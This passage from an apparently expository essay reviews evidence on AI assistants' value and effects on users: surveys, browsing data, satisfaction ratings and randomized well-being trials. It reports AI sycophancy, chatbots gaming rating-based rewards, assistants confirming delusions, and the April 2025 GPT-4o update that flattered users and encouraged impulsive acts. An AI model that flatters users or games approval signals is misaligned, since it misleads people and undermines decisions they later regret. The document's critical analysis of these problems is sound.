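which compares using TikTok with being the only one without it. If the product did not exist, the person would get u(0, 0), which Bursztyn and colleagues set to zero. The surplus from the product's existence is therefore just u(1, X). The usual measure is right only if u(0, X) is also zero, meaning that people who don't use the product are unaffected by those who do. For TikTok, u(1, X) is −$24 and the usual surplus is $55, so u(0, X) is −$79. Most of what looks like a benefit of TikTok is relief from being left out.

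When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, the value of the product's existence stayed large and positive. This suggests that the students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies or enjoying the idea of getting others off their phones. A more serious problem is that only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study (57 percent for TikTok and 46 percent for Instagram). People who would never consider leaving may be happier with the apps than those who agreed.

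Unlike a social network, an AI assistant doesn't become more useful for a question about back pain when other people use it. But people also use assistants to compete, so what they would pay can depend on how many others use them. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. The parents gave an answer for each scenario, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the other teenagers in their state used AI. On average, they would pay over 60 percent more in the 80 percent scenario than in the 20 percent one.

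The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had learned with unrestricted AI later did nearly 20 percent worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, but they were willing to pay just as much for it. However, 57 percent of them said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents. Willingness to pay measured parents' fear that their child would fall behind as well as any benefit from the assistant.

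Nearly half the respondents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2026 survey use AI for work, where keeping up with colleagues could matter in the same way. How much of the $172 billion comes from such pressure is unknown. Researchers could find out by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give up AI if their coworkers or classmates did too.

Social pressure can also make people understate their demand. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about assistants for five purposes, from office administration to romance. People reported the least interest in romantic companions, and less interest than they thought others had. Ash and colleagues infer that embarrassment led people to understate their interest. After they correct for this, the estimated surplus from a free romantic companion turns positive. The correction assumes that people's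 beliefs about others reveal their own wants, which is plausible for an embarrassing product but hard to verify.

### What households did with their time

Researchers can avoid relying on stated prices by observing what people do after they start using an assistant. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. By the end of that period, about 16 percent of the households had used ChatGPT on those computers at least once.

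Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, for example because someone there has just started looking for a job. Blank and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that makes households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but has no other effect on how their browsing changes. A randomly assigned offer, like the chatbot link that some patients in Sichuan received, is an ideal instrument. No one had assigned ChatGPT to these households at random, so the researchers used each household's browsing in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

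The researchers had a language model list five main activities for each website and judge which of them ChatGPT could help with. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet qualify, while Facebook and Netflix do not. Households with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by December 2024. The researchers compared how browsing changed in more and less exposed households of similar age, income and region. They then divided that difference by the difference in adoption to estimate how using ChatGPT changed browsing, the same adjustment as dividing by take-up in the sleep example.

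By this estimate, ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times what it would otherwise have been. Time on productive tasks, such as schoolwork, job search and shopping, did not change, even counting the time spent on ChatGPT. Yet households used ChatGPT mostly around productive tasks. Stanford Report's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI’s benefits* gives the example of people who used it while visiting tax websites during tax season. Blank and colleagues conclude that households got more done in each hour of online chores. They estimate this gain at 76 to 176 percent, using a model of how people divide their time.

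Those percentages depend heavily on the model, because the researchers could see how long people spent on chores but not how many they finished. The leisure estimate is also sensitive to small differences. Dividing by 2.5 percentage points multiplies any difference by 40, so a gap of about 4 percent in leisure browsing between more and less exposed households is enough to produce the whole effect. Other things could cause a gap that small. For example, a family whose teenager used Quizlet heavily in 2021 may have moved on to more entertaining websites once the teenager left school. Blank and colleagues adjust for demographics and for the broad mix of sites each household visited, which makes this less likely but can't rule it out. They also had no data from phones, so some of the extra leisure on computers may have moved there from phones.

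If the effect is real, whether it made people better off depends on what they did with the time. Blank and colleagues count more leisure as a gain, as economists usually do. According to Stanford Report, people spent much of the extra leisure on online pastimes, including social media and recreational use of ChatGPT. An extra hour on TikTok would count as a benefit of AI by this standard, although most of the TikTok users in the college experiment would have paid to have everyone stop using it.

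## Satisfaction ratings and what they miss

A satisfaction rating is a user's own judgment of an answer, a conversation or a service, such as a thumbs-up or a score from one to five. Ratings are cheaper to collect than economists' estimates of what AI is worth to people. Some users tell the company that runs an assistant right away whether they liked an answer, while economists have to recruit people and ask them to imagine a month without AI.

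### How companies use ratings

ChatGPT and Claude let users click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Other services ask for a score when the conversation ends, or show two answers side by side and ask which is better. When a company tests a new version of its assistant against the old one, ratings can help it choose between them.

Companies also train assistants on ratings. In a common method, developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The assistant then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call such a score a reward signal and usually combine several.

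An assistant trained this way learns to produce whatever tends to go with a good rating, which may have little to do with the quality of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions from its users. Many of the messages that had received these reactions were affectionate goodbyes, and after training the chatbot began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the version trained hardest on the reactions.

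*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat service already in public use, lists other ways in which ratings mislead. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and click it when they get a final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore scores long answers higher than questions. This could be harmful in medicine, since participants in the Oxford trial often left out details that a question might have brought out. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging pleasantries, so the model scores flattery higher too. The developers decided not to train directly on predicted thumbs-up and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

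### From a good rating to a benefit

If users rate an assistant highly, it is natural to conclude that it leaves them better off. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The users who give ratings resemble the users who don't.
2. A rating reflects what the user got from the assistant.
3. What pleased the user was good for them.
4. The user would have done worse without the assistant.

### Who gives ratings

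Very few users rate an assistant's responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between a random sample of 372 Google software developers and a chat assistant they use while writing code. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent.

Ratings from a small share of conversations would be enough if those conversations were chosen at random. But users choose when to rate, which can distort the result in either direction. Suppose 600 of 1,000 conversations go well. If users rate 3 percent of the good conversations and 1 percent of the bad ones, the company gets 18 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 82 percent. If they rate 1 percent of the good ones and 3 percent of the bad ones, it gets 6 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 33 percent. In both cases,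 60 percent of the conversations went well. Collecting more ratings would make the approval rate more precise but would not correct the distortion.

To get a signal that doesn't depend on clicking, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each message that developers wrote in reply to the assistant. About 7 percent of turns were negative in tone and 1 percent were positive. This signal covers 13 times as many turns as thumbs ratings do, but it is biased toward negative reactions, because developers have to complain about a bad answer to get a better one and can go back to work after a good one without replying.

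Asking every user for a rating helps, but most may not answer. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that guided Amazon Alexa users through recipes and home repairs. It asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each of 30,000 conversations and got one in 16.7 percent of them. The average was 3.44, but the scores clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people with strong opinions were the most likely to answer.

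Dissatisfied users also leave, and a company can't survey people who are gone. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return than satisfied ones. If 60 percent of all users in that example are satisfied, a survey of current users would show 68 percent. Researchers can make this problem worse when they clean their data. Nam and colleagues included only developers who had made more than ten requests, and Ferreira and colleagues dropped conversations with fewer than three turns, so neither study includes people who gave up after one bad answer.

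### What a rating reflects

A rating could still be a good measure of what that user got from the conversation. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues took 100 rated conversations, 20 for each score from 1 to 5. Three judges read the transcripts and scored them from the user's point of view. The researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive.

| | Judges with each other | Judges with users |
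|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 80% | 61% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here they would agree by chance about half the time, so 61 percent agreement is only a little better than chance.

Ferreira and colleagues think the judges applied stricter standards than users, because the judges' scores averaged 2.7 and the users' averaged 3.4. But the sample had 20 conversations at each user score, so the users' average in it must be 3.0, and the 3.4 must come from the full set of ratings. The gap within the sample is therefore 0.3 points. Stricter standards would also not explain why judges and users ranked the conversations so differently.

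Weak agreement between users and judges means that much of what goes into a rating isn't visible in the conversation, such as the user's mood, their expectations and, for a cook, whether the sauce turned out well. Users may have known things that the judges didn't, so weak agreement doesn't prove that they rated badly.

Users can also misjudge the help they received. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be happy with code that contains a subtle error, or annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand. In the Oxford trial, participants were hardly better than chance at distinguishing a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, so they could not have rated those suggestions reliably. In another trial, software developers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Ratings also rarely reveal what went wrong. One user interviewed for *Feedback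 by Design* (2026) found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong.

### Conversations that please users and may harm them

Users may accurately report that they are satisfied even when they haven't benefited. People like to hear that they are right, so an assistant can satisfy them through sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user already thinks or wants to hear, whether through open flattery or by leaving out an unwelcome fact.

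*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 leading models and humans responded to people describing what they had done. The models affirmed the person's actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. They also became more certain that they were right, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), and still preferred the sycophantic assistant.

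To see how people rate such conversations in ordinary use rather than in experiments, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation makes people's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or gets them to act against their values.

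A transcript seldom shows a user's values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe."

| | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
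|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant validates questionable beliefs (about 1 in 245 conversations) | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong (about 1 in 210) | The user leaves moral judgment to the assistant (1 in 2,100) |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over important decisions (about 1 in 113) | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

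Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could severely distort someone's beliefs. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

These frequencies are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and this figure counts grades of "mild" and "moderate" as agreeing, even though the study uses the line between them to decide which conversations are worrying.

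The researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether they concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. If the rated conversations resemble the others, most of these cases were moderate, so the finding mainly concerns people who kept asking what to do and liked being told, rather than people with delusions.

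The share of thumbs-up was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's responses against their own values, or had adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some had sent a message drafted by Claude to a romantic interest or a relative and immediately regretted it, writing afterwards, "It wasn't me." Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time, describes this as a gap between how people see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterward.

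The evidence for that gap is weaker than it sounds. Nobody in the study gave ratings both before and after acting, so the lower ratings come from a different set of conversations. The grading model also often identified those conversations by the user's expressions of regret, and people who write "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to click the thumbs-up.

Beliefs were the exception, because users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they took for conspirators, and most went on believing. This is the study's most troubling result about whether ratings can reveal harm, because people who don't know they have been misled see no reason to complain.

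Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Upset people, for example, may give higher ratings whatever the assistant does. Users may also sincerely want to hand over some decisions, and on a simple desire theory they are better off when the assistant decides for them. Some users later felt regret, but this matters only if the theory is restricted to desires that people endorse on reflection.

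Training on preferences need not be as harmful as these ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so using the model did not noticeably increase or reduce disempowerment. The developers had trained the model to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset people's preference for being told what to do.

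### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the link between pleasing people and benefiting them. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their reasoning, or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

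The researchers chose the topics so that flattery could do damage. In each, the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Users of the sycophantic assistant rated their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. But they reported less satisfaction with real social contact, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant. Although they felt better after each session, the three assistants did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

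Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral assistant felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but the difference was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic one. A further experiment with 1,099 people found no sign that discussing a conflict with the assistant in one conversation made participants think worse of the other person.

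A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Because they chose topics on which flattery is risky, the effect could be smaller in everyday use. It could be larger, though, for people who talk to an assistant every day for years.

In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most of them (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that let its users vote would have picked the assistant that left people less satisfied with their friends.

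### The comparison that ratings lack

The man with back pain might give his assistant five stars. His rating at best measures Y(1), and it contains no information about Y(0), how his back would have felt without the assistant. This is true even if he is a typical user and his back really feels better, and even though less pain is certainly good for him.

Even if every user gave a rating, and all of them judged accurately and wisely, the average would describe only how things went with the assistant, not how they would have gone without it. Asking users whether they would have managed on their own doesn't help much, since they would have to guess.

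Ibrahim and colleagues' figures on social satisfaction can't show whether either assistant was better than none. The trial's fourth group had no assistant, but it completed only the first and last surveys, and social satisfaction was measured in the surveys that the other groups completed during the three weeks. The first and last surveys did cover three of the trial's main outcomes: how well people felt understood by others, how open they were to being wrong, and how favorably they saw themselves. For these outcomes, the main text of the paper compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one but reports no comparison with the group that had no assistant. Its conclusions are about which kind of assistant is worse, even though the trial included the group needed to test whether any assistant helped.

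### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Over the weekend it became clear that the new version was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

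OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. Because no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh these opinions against each other. It relied on the users' approval over the testers' unease, and now says this was "the wrong call."

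OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used those ratings as one of its checks on the result. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will not detect the problem. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were independent of the signal used to train the model.

It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report testing it by retraining the model without the new signal. It also says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can worsen sycophancy in some cases. In response to the episode, the company added tests for sycophancy and promised to hold back launches over behavior problems, even when users like the new version.

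### What ratings are good for

User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days. A randomized trial could not have done this, because it takes weeks or months and covers one version of an assistant. Ratings arrive within minutes, cost almost nothing and cover every subject people ask about.

Satisfaction ratings are also good at detecting obvious failures. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. When code doesn't run or an assistant can't find a recipe, the user notices immediately. In the study of Alexa users, people who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while people who never started one gave 3.05. Some of that difference may arise because people who like an assistant keep using it, but completing the task probably explains some of it too.

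Satisfaction ratings are most useful when users can quickly check the result, as they often can with code. They are least useful for advice about a relationship or a rare disease, where the consequences come later and may never be traced to the advice.

One remedy is to ask users later, since many people say that they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on the systems that recommend videos and posts, proposes showing people a summary of what they have watched over the past month and asking how well it matches their goals. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

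*RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment with two versions of a small language model, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given with hindsight, after some of the consequences had become known. Users were at first marginally more satisfied with the version trained on immediate ratings. Once they learned how things had turned out, they were more satisfied with the version trained on hindsight, regretted their decisions less often and had done better. Users' immediate ratings of that version also correlated positively with how well they did, while the researchers found no significant correlation for the other version.

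*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a registered trial, compares the ratings people give before and after they learn the truth, and measures what they would pay for an assistant that fits their ratings. Companies can sometimes check ratings against what customers do next. Researchers at Alibaba, for example, checked them against repeat contacts to customer service.

A later rating still depends on the user finding out what happened. Someone who came to believe a conspiracy theory with an assistant's help may be just as grateful a month later. Later ratings also get fewer responses, as happened in the survey of Character.AI users.

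Asking users to rate the assistant later still doesn't show how they would have done without it. Researchers can include a later satisfaction question in a randomized trial, but they have to ask people how satisfied they are with how their problem turned out, because the comparison group had no assistant to rate.

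## Trials of well-being: giving access and taking it away

Researchers can measure how assistants affect well-being with two kinds of randomized trial. They can give an assistant to people who don't have one, while a comparison group goes without. Or they can start with people who already use one and pay a randomly chosen group to stop, which economists call a deactivation experiment. Allcott and colleagues ran this kind of trial when they studied a month without Facebook.

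Giving access measures the effect on new users, while taking it away measures the effect on established ones, and the two effects can differ. Suppose an assistant teaches a woman a breathing exercise that helps her sleep. Her sleep would improve in a trial that gave her the assistant, but it would not worsen in a trial that took the assistant away a year later, because she would still know the exercise. Now suppose a man has let an assistant check his letters for three years and has lost touch with the colleague who used to do it. Two weeks without the assistant might be miserable, even though he managed well before he had it. A trial that took the assistant away might therefore show a larger benefit than one that had given it to him in the first place.

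The two kinds of trial also study different people. Trials that take access away study established users, who liked the assistant enough to keep it, whereas trials that give access include people who will soon lose interest. As assistants spread, people who have never used one become rarer and less typical. In many trials, researchers therefore instruct people, many of whom already use AI, to have extra conversations with a particular chatbot, which isn't giving access in the strict sense.

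### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues ran their deactivation experiment between May and July 2026. The 625 participants were Americans whose main assistant was ChatGPT and who used it for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3 percent of the topics in the conversations they shared. The experiment therefore tests for social side effects of ordinary use rather than of AI companions.

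Participants were randomly assigned to go without AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). The one-day break gave the comparison group something similar to do, which makes people less likely to drop out or to guess what the researchers hope to find. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone.

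Participants filled in one survey before the experiment, four during it and a final survey two weeks after it. On most other days they briefly reported their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had socialized and worked. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
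| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 SD | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | No (p = 0.053) |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 SD | No (p = 0.077) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |

A drop of 0.10 SD is small, enough to move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The published p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The average difference in time spent socializing over the two weeks was not significant, although the gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day. According to the paper's summary, however, people without AI spent significantly more time socializing.

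Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly during the experiment or two weeks later. But Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, and effects on mood may be much smaller. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025) describes a far larger deactivation experiment, in which leaving Facebook improved emotional well-being by 0.06 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.04 SD. If giving up AI had an effect of that size, a trial with 625 people would almost certainly not detect it.

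### Asking people instead

Zhao and colleagues propose that someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and work emails could become less lonely without it because assistants replace small exchanges with other people. Without ChatGPT, someone who needs ideas for a project may talk to a colleague, and someone deciding what to cook may call a relative, which also keeps up the relationship.

Some participants described exactly this. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7 percent of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, and 18.8 percent mentioned seeking out more company or staying longer in conversations. Some people said they had spent less time on their devices (9.2 percent) or had been more present when talking to others (8.5 percent). About 42 percent reported little or no change. The proposed mechanism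 is plausible, but few answers clearly described it.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated how much going without AI had increased socializing after one week, and how strongly socializing at that point was related to loneliness at the end among people who had started out equally lonely. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect on loneliness that may have passed through socializing. This was 0.025 SD (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057). For satisfaction with social contact, it was 0.054 SD.

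The second step is weak because the trial randomly assigned people to go without AI, but not to socialize more. People may have gone out more because they were already starting to feel less lonely, or a friend's visit may have affected both their loneliness and how much they socialized. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say only that social contact may have contributed.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily hours of use made no difference. Perhaps assistants displace other people gradually, as routines change. But the length of time people had held an account was not randomly assigned. Early users may differ from later ones in age, work or character, and those differences could explain the result.

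### How far to trust the result

Participants knew which group they were in. Someone who had spent two weeks without AI might report a benefit because they wanted the effort to have been worthwhile, or because they sensed that the researchers expected one. Two weeks after the experiment, people from the 14-day group reported using AI less than the comparison group did (by 0.43 SD), but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. This mismatch is a reason to worry about the self-reports, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because the records covered only 326 people and varied a great deal.

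On the other hand, people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too, and the participants didn't. During the two weeks without AI, only loneliness and social contact changed significantly, as one would expect if the effect came from seeing people. Participants reported the greater sense of competence and autonomy only in the later survey.

Loneliness was still lower after participants had gone back to AI, which also has two possible explanations. Participants may have kept up contact they resumed during the break, such as calls to a sister. Or a tendency to give more favorable answers may have persisted. Later surveys can't distinguish the two without evidence beyond participants' own accounts, such as phone records or reports from friends.

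The sample also left out the people who value AI most, because only those willing to stop for $40 a week could take part, so the result describes users who can give up their assistant fairly easily. On the curve fitted to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of AI users would refuse that much to give it up for a month. Someone with dyslexia who relies on an assistant for every letter they write might well be among them, and could lose far more by stopping than the average participant did.

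There are also doubts about the choice of statistical model and about dropouts, who were more common in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues had registered a simpler analysis, which compared the groups at the end of the experiment. They report that it gives estimates of similar size after they correct for dropouts. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is unfavorable to its product.

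The experiment is good evidence that two weeks without AI can make some regular users slightly less lonely. It is much weaker evidence about whether assistants make their users worse off overall, because participants also gave up whatever help the assistant provided, and the surveys measured little of that loss beyond working time.

### Following advice from a chatbot

Most other trials of general-purpose chatbots assign people conversations. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed the advice. The share was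 still above 60 percent when following the advice would be hard to reverse or take a lot of time.

The advice did not noticeably improve their lives. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and satisfaction into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had received advice scored 0.09 lower than the control group. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. In the meantime, between 6 and 8 percent of people crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, and the rate was about the same whether or not they had discussed a problem.

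However, the control group also talked to the chatbot for the same length of time, about hobbies and interests. Like a company's test of one version against another, the trial can't show how people would have done with no chatbot. If any friendly conversation with a chatbot helps or harms people, both groups would have been affected, and the effect would not show up in the comparison. The control conversations even contained advice, which 59.5 percent of the control group said they had followed.

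The temporary drop in well-being needs the same care, because the hobby conversations had briefly cheered people up. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't show that discussing a problem made anyone feel worse than not talking to a chatbot would have. Luettgau and colleagues designed the control group to isolate the effect of discussing problems, and it does that well. But the finding in the paper's full title, that advice "does not improve" well-being, holds only in comparison with chatting about hobbies.

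Within each group, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This held equally for advice on hobbies and advice on personal problems. People who are ready to change something in their lives probably follow advice more often and feel better a few weeks later, whatever the advice was.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

A single conversation may be too little to affect anyone's life. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. All nine resulting groups used a chatbot, including the paper's "controls", which were text for the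 mode of conversation and free choice for the topic.

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because the study had no group without a chatbot. Holidays or the time of year could have caused the changes instead.

The trial's better-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

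Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot weakens even the randomized comparisons. Fang and colleagues report that, among people who spent equal time with it, those assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, and voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users. But the assignment changed how much time people spent. Users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users 4.4. A text user who spent six minutes a day was unusually keen, while a voice user who did so was typical, so comparing people with equal times undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

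### Warm and cold chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that made its answers warmer and more personal. They added or subtracted this pattern to produce five versions, ranging from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

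In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and more of them wanted AI companionship in the future. Of all participants, 23 percent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. A company that tested a warm chatbot only in single sessions would overestimate how much people will enjoy it later.

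After a month, users of warm and cold versions did not differ significantly in emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or in loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects of warmth. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of having a chatbot, because everyone in these groups had one. The trial also assigned topics at random, and people who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD.

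To get closer to a no-assistant comparison, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people who had one conversation at the start of the month and none with the study's chatbot after that. People who discussed personal matters for four weeks ended the month in about the same emotional health as this second sample. Those who discussed politics were 0.09 SD better off, although the reported interval (0.08 to 0.25) isn't centered on that figure, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. A month of personal conversations may therefore do no harm but provide less benefit than other conversations could.

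But participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Although both samples came from the same pool of volunteers and the researchers adjusted for initial health, people who sign up for 21 sessions may differ from people who sign up for two. The single session was also not equivalent to a month without AI, because participants could use any other assistant. A third of those in the four-week trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before it.

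### A chatbot, a stranger and a diary

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports one small trial with a proper comparison. The trial involved 296 students at the University of British Columbia in their first semester, when many people are lonely. For two weeks, each student texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Sam's instructions drew on research into what makes people feel supported.

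Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, worked no better than writing in a journal.

The journal group had no assistant for the purpose but did have a daily task, so the groups differed less in attention and routine than if some students had done nothing. However, with about 100 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

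The result still fits their explanation. If a few texts from a stranger reduce loneliness and a supportive chatbot doesn't, people lose something when a chatbot replaces that contact. Whether a chatbot replaces it depends on what they would otherwise have done. A student who would have texted a classmate may be worse off with Sam, while one who would have sat alone in her room is probably no worse off.

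### Apps built for mental health

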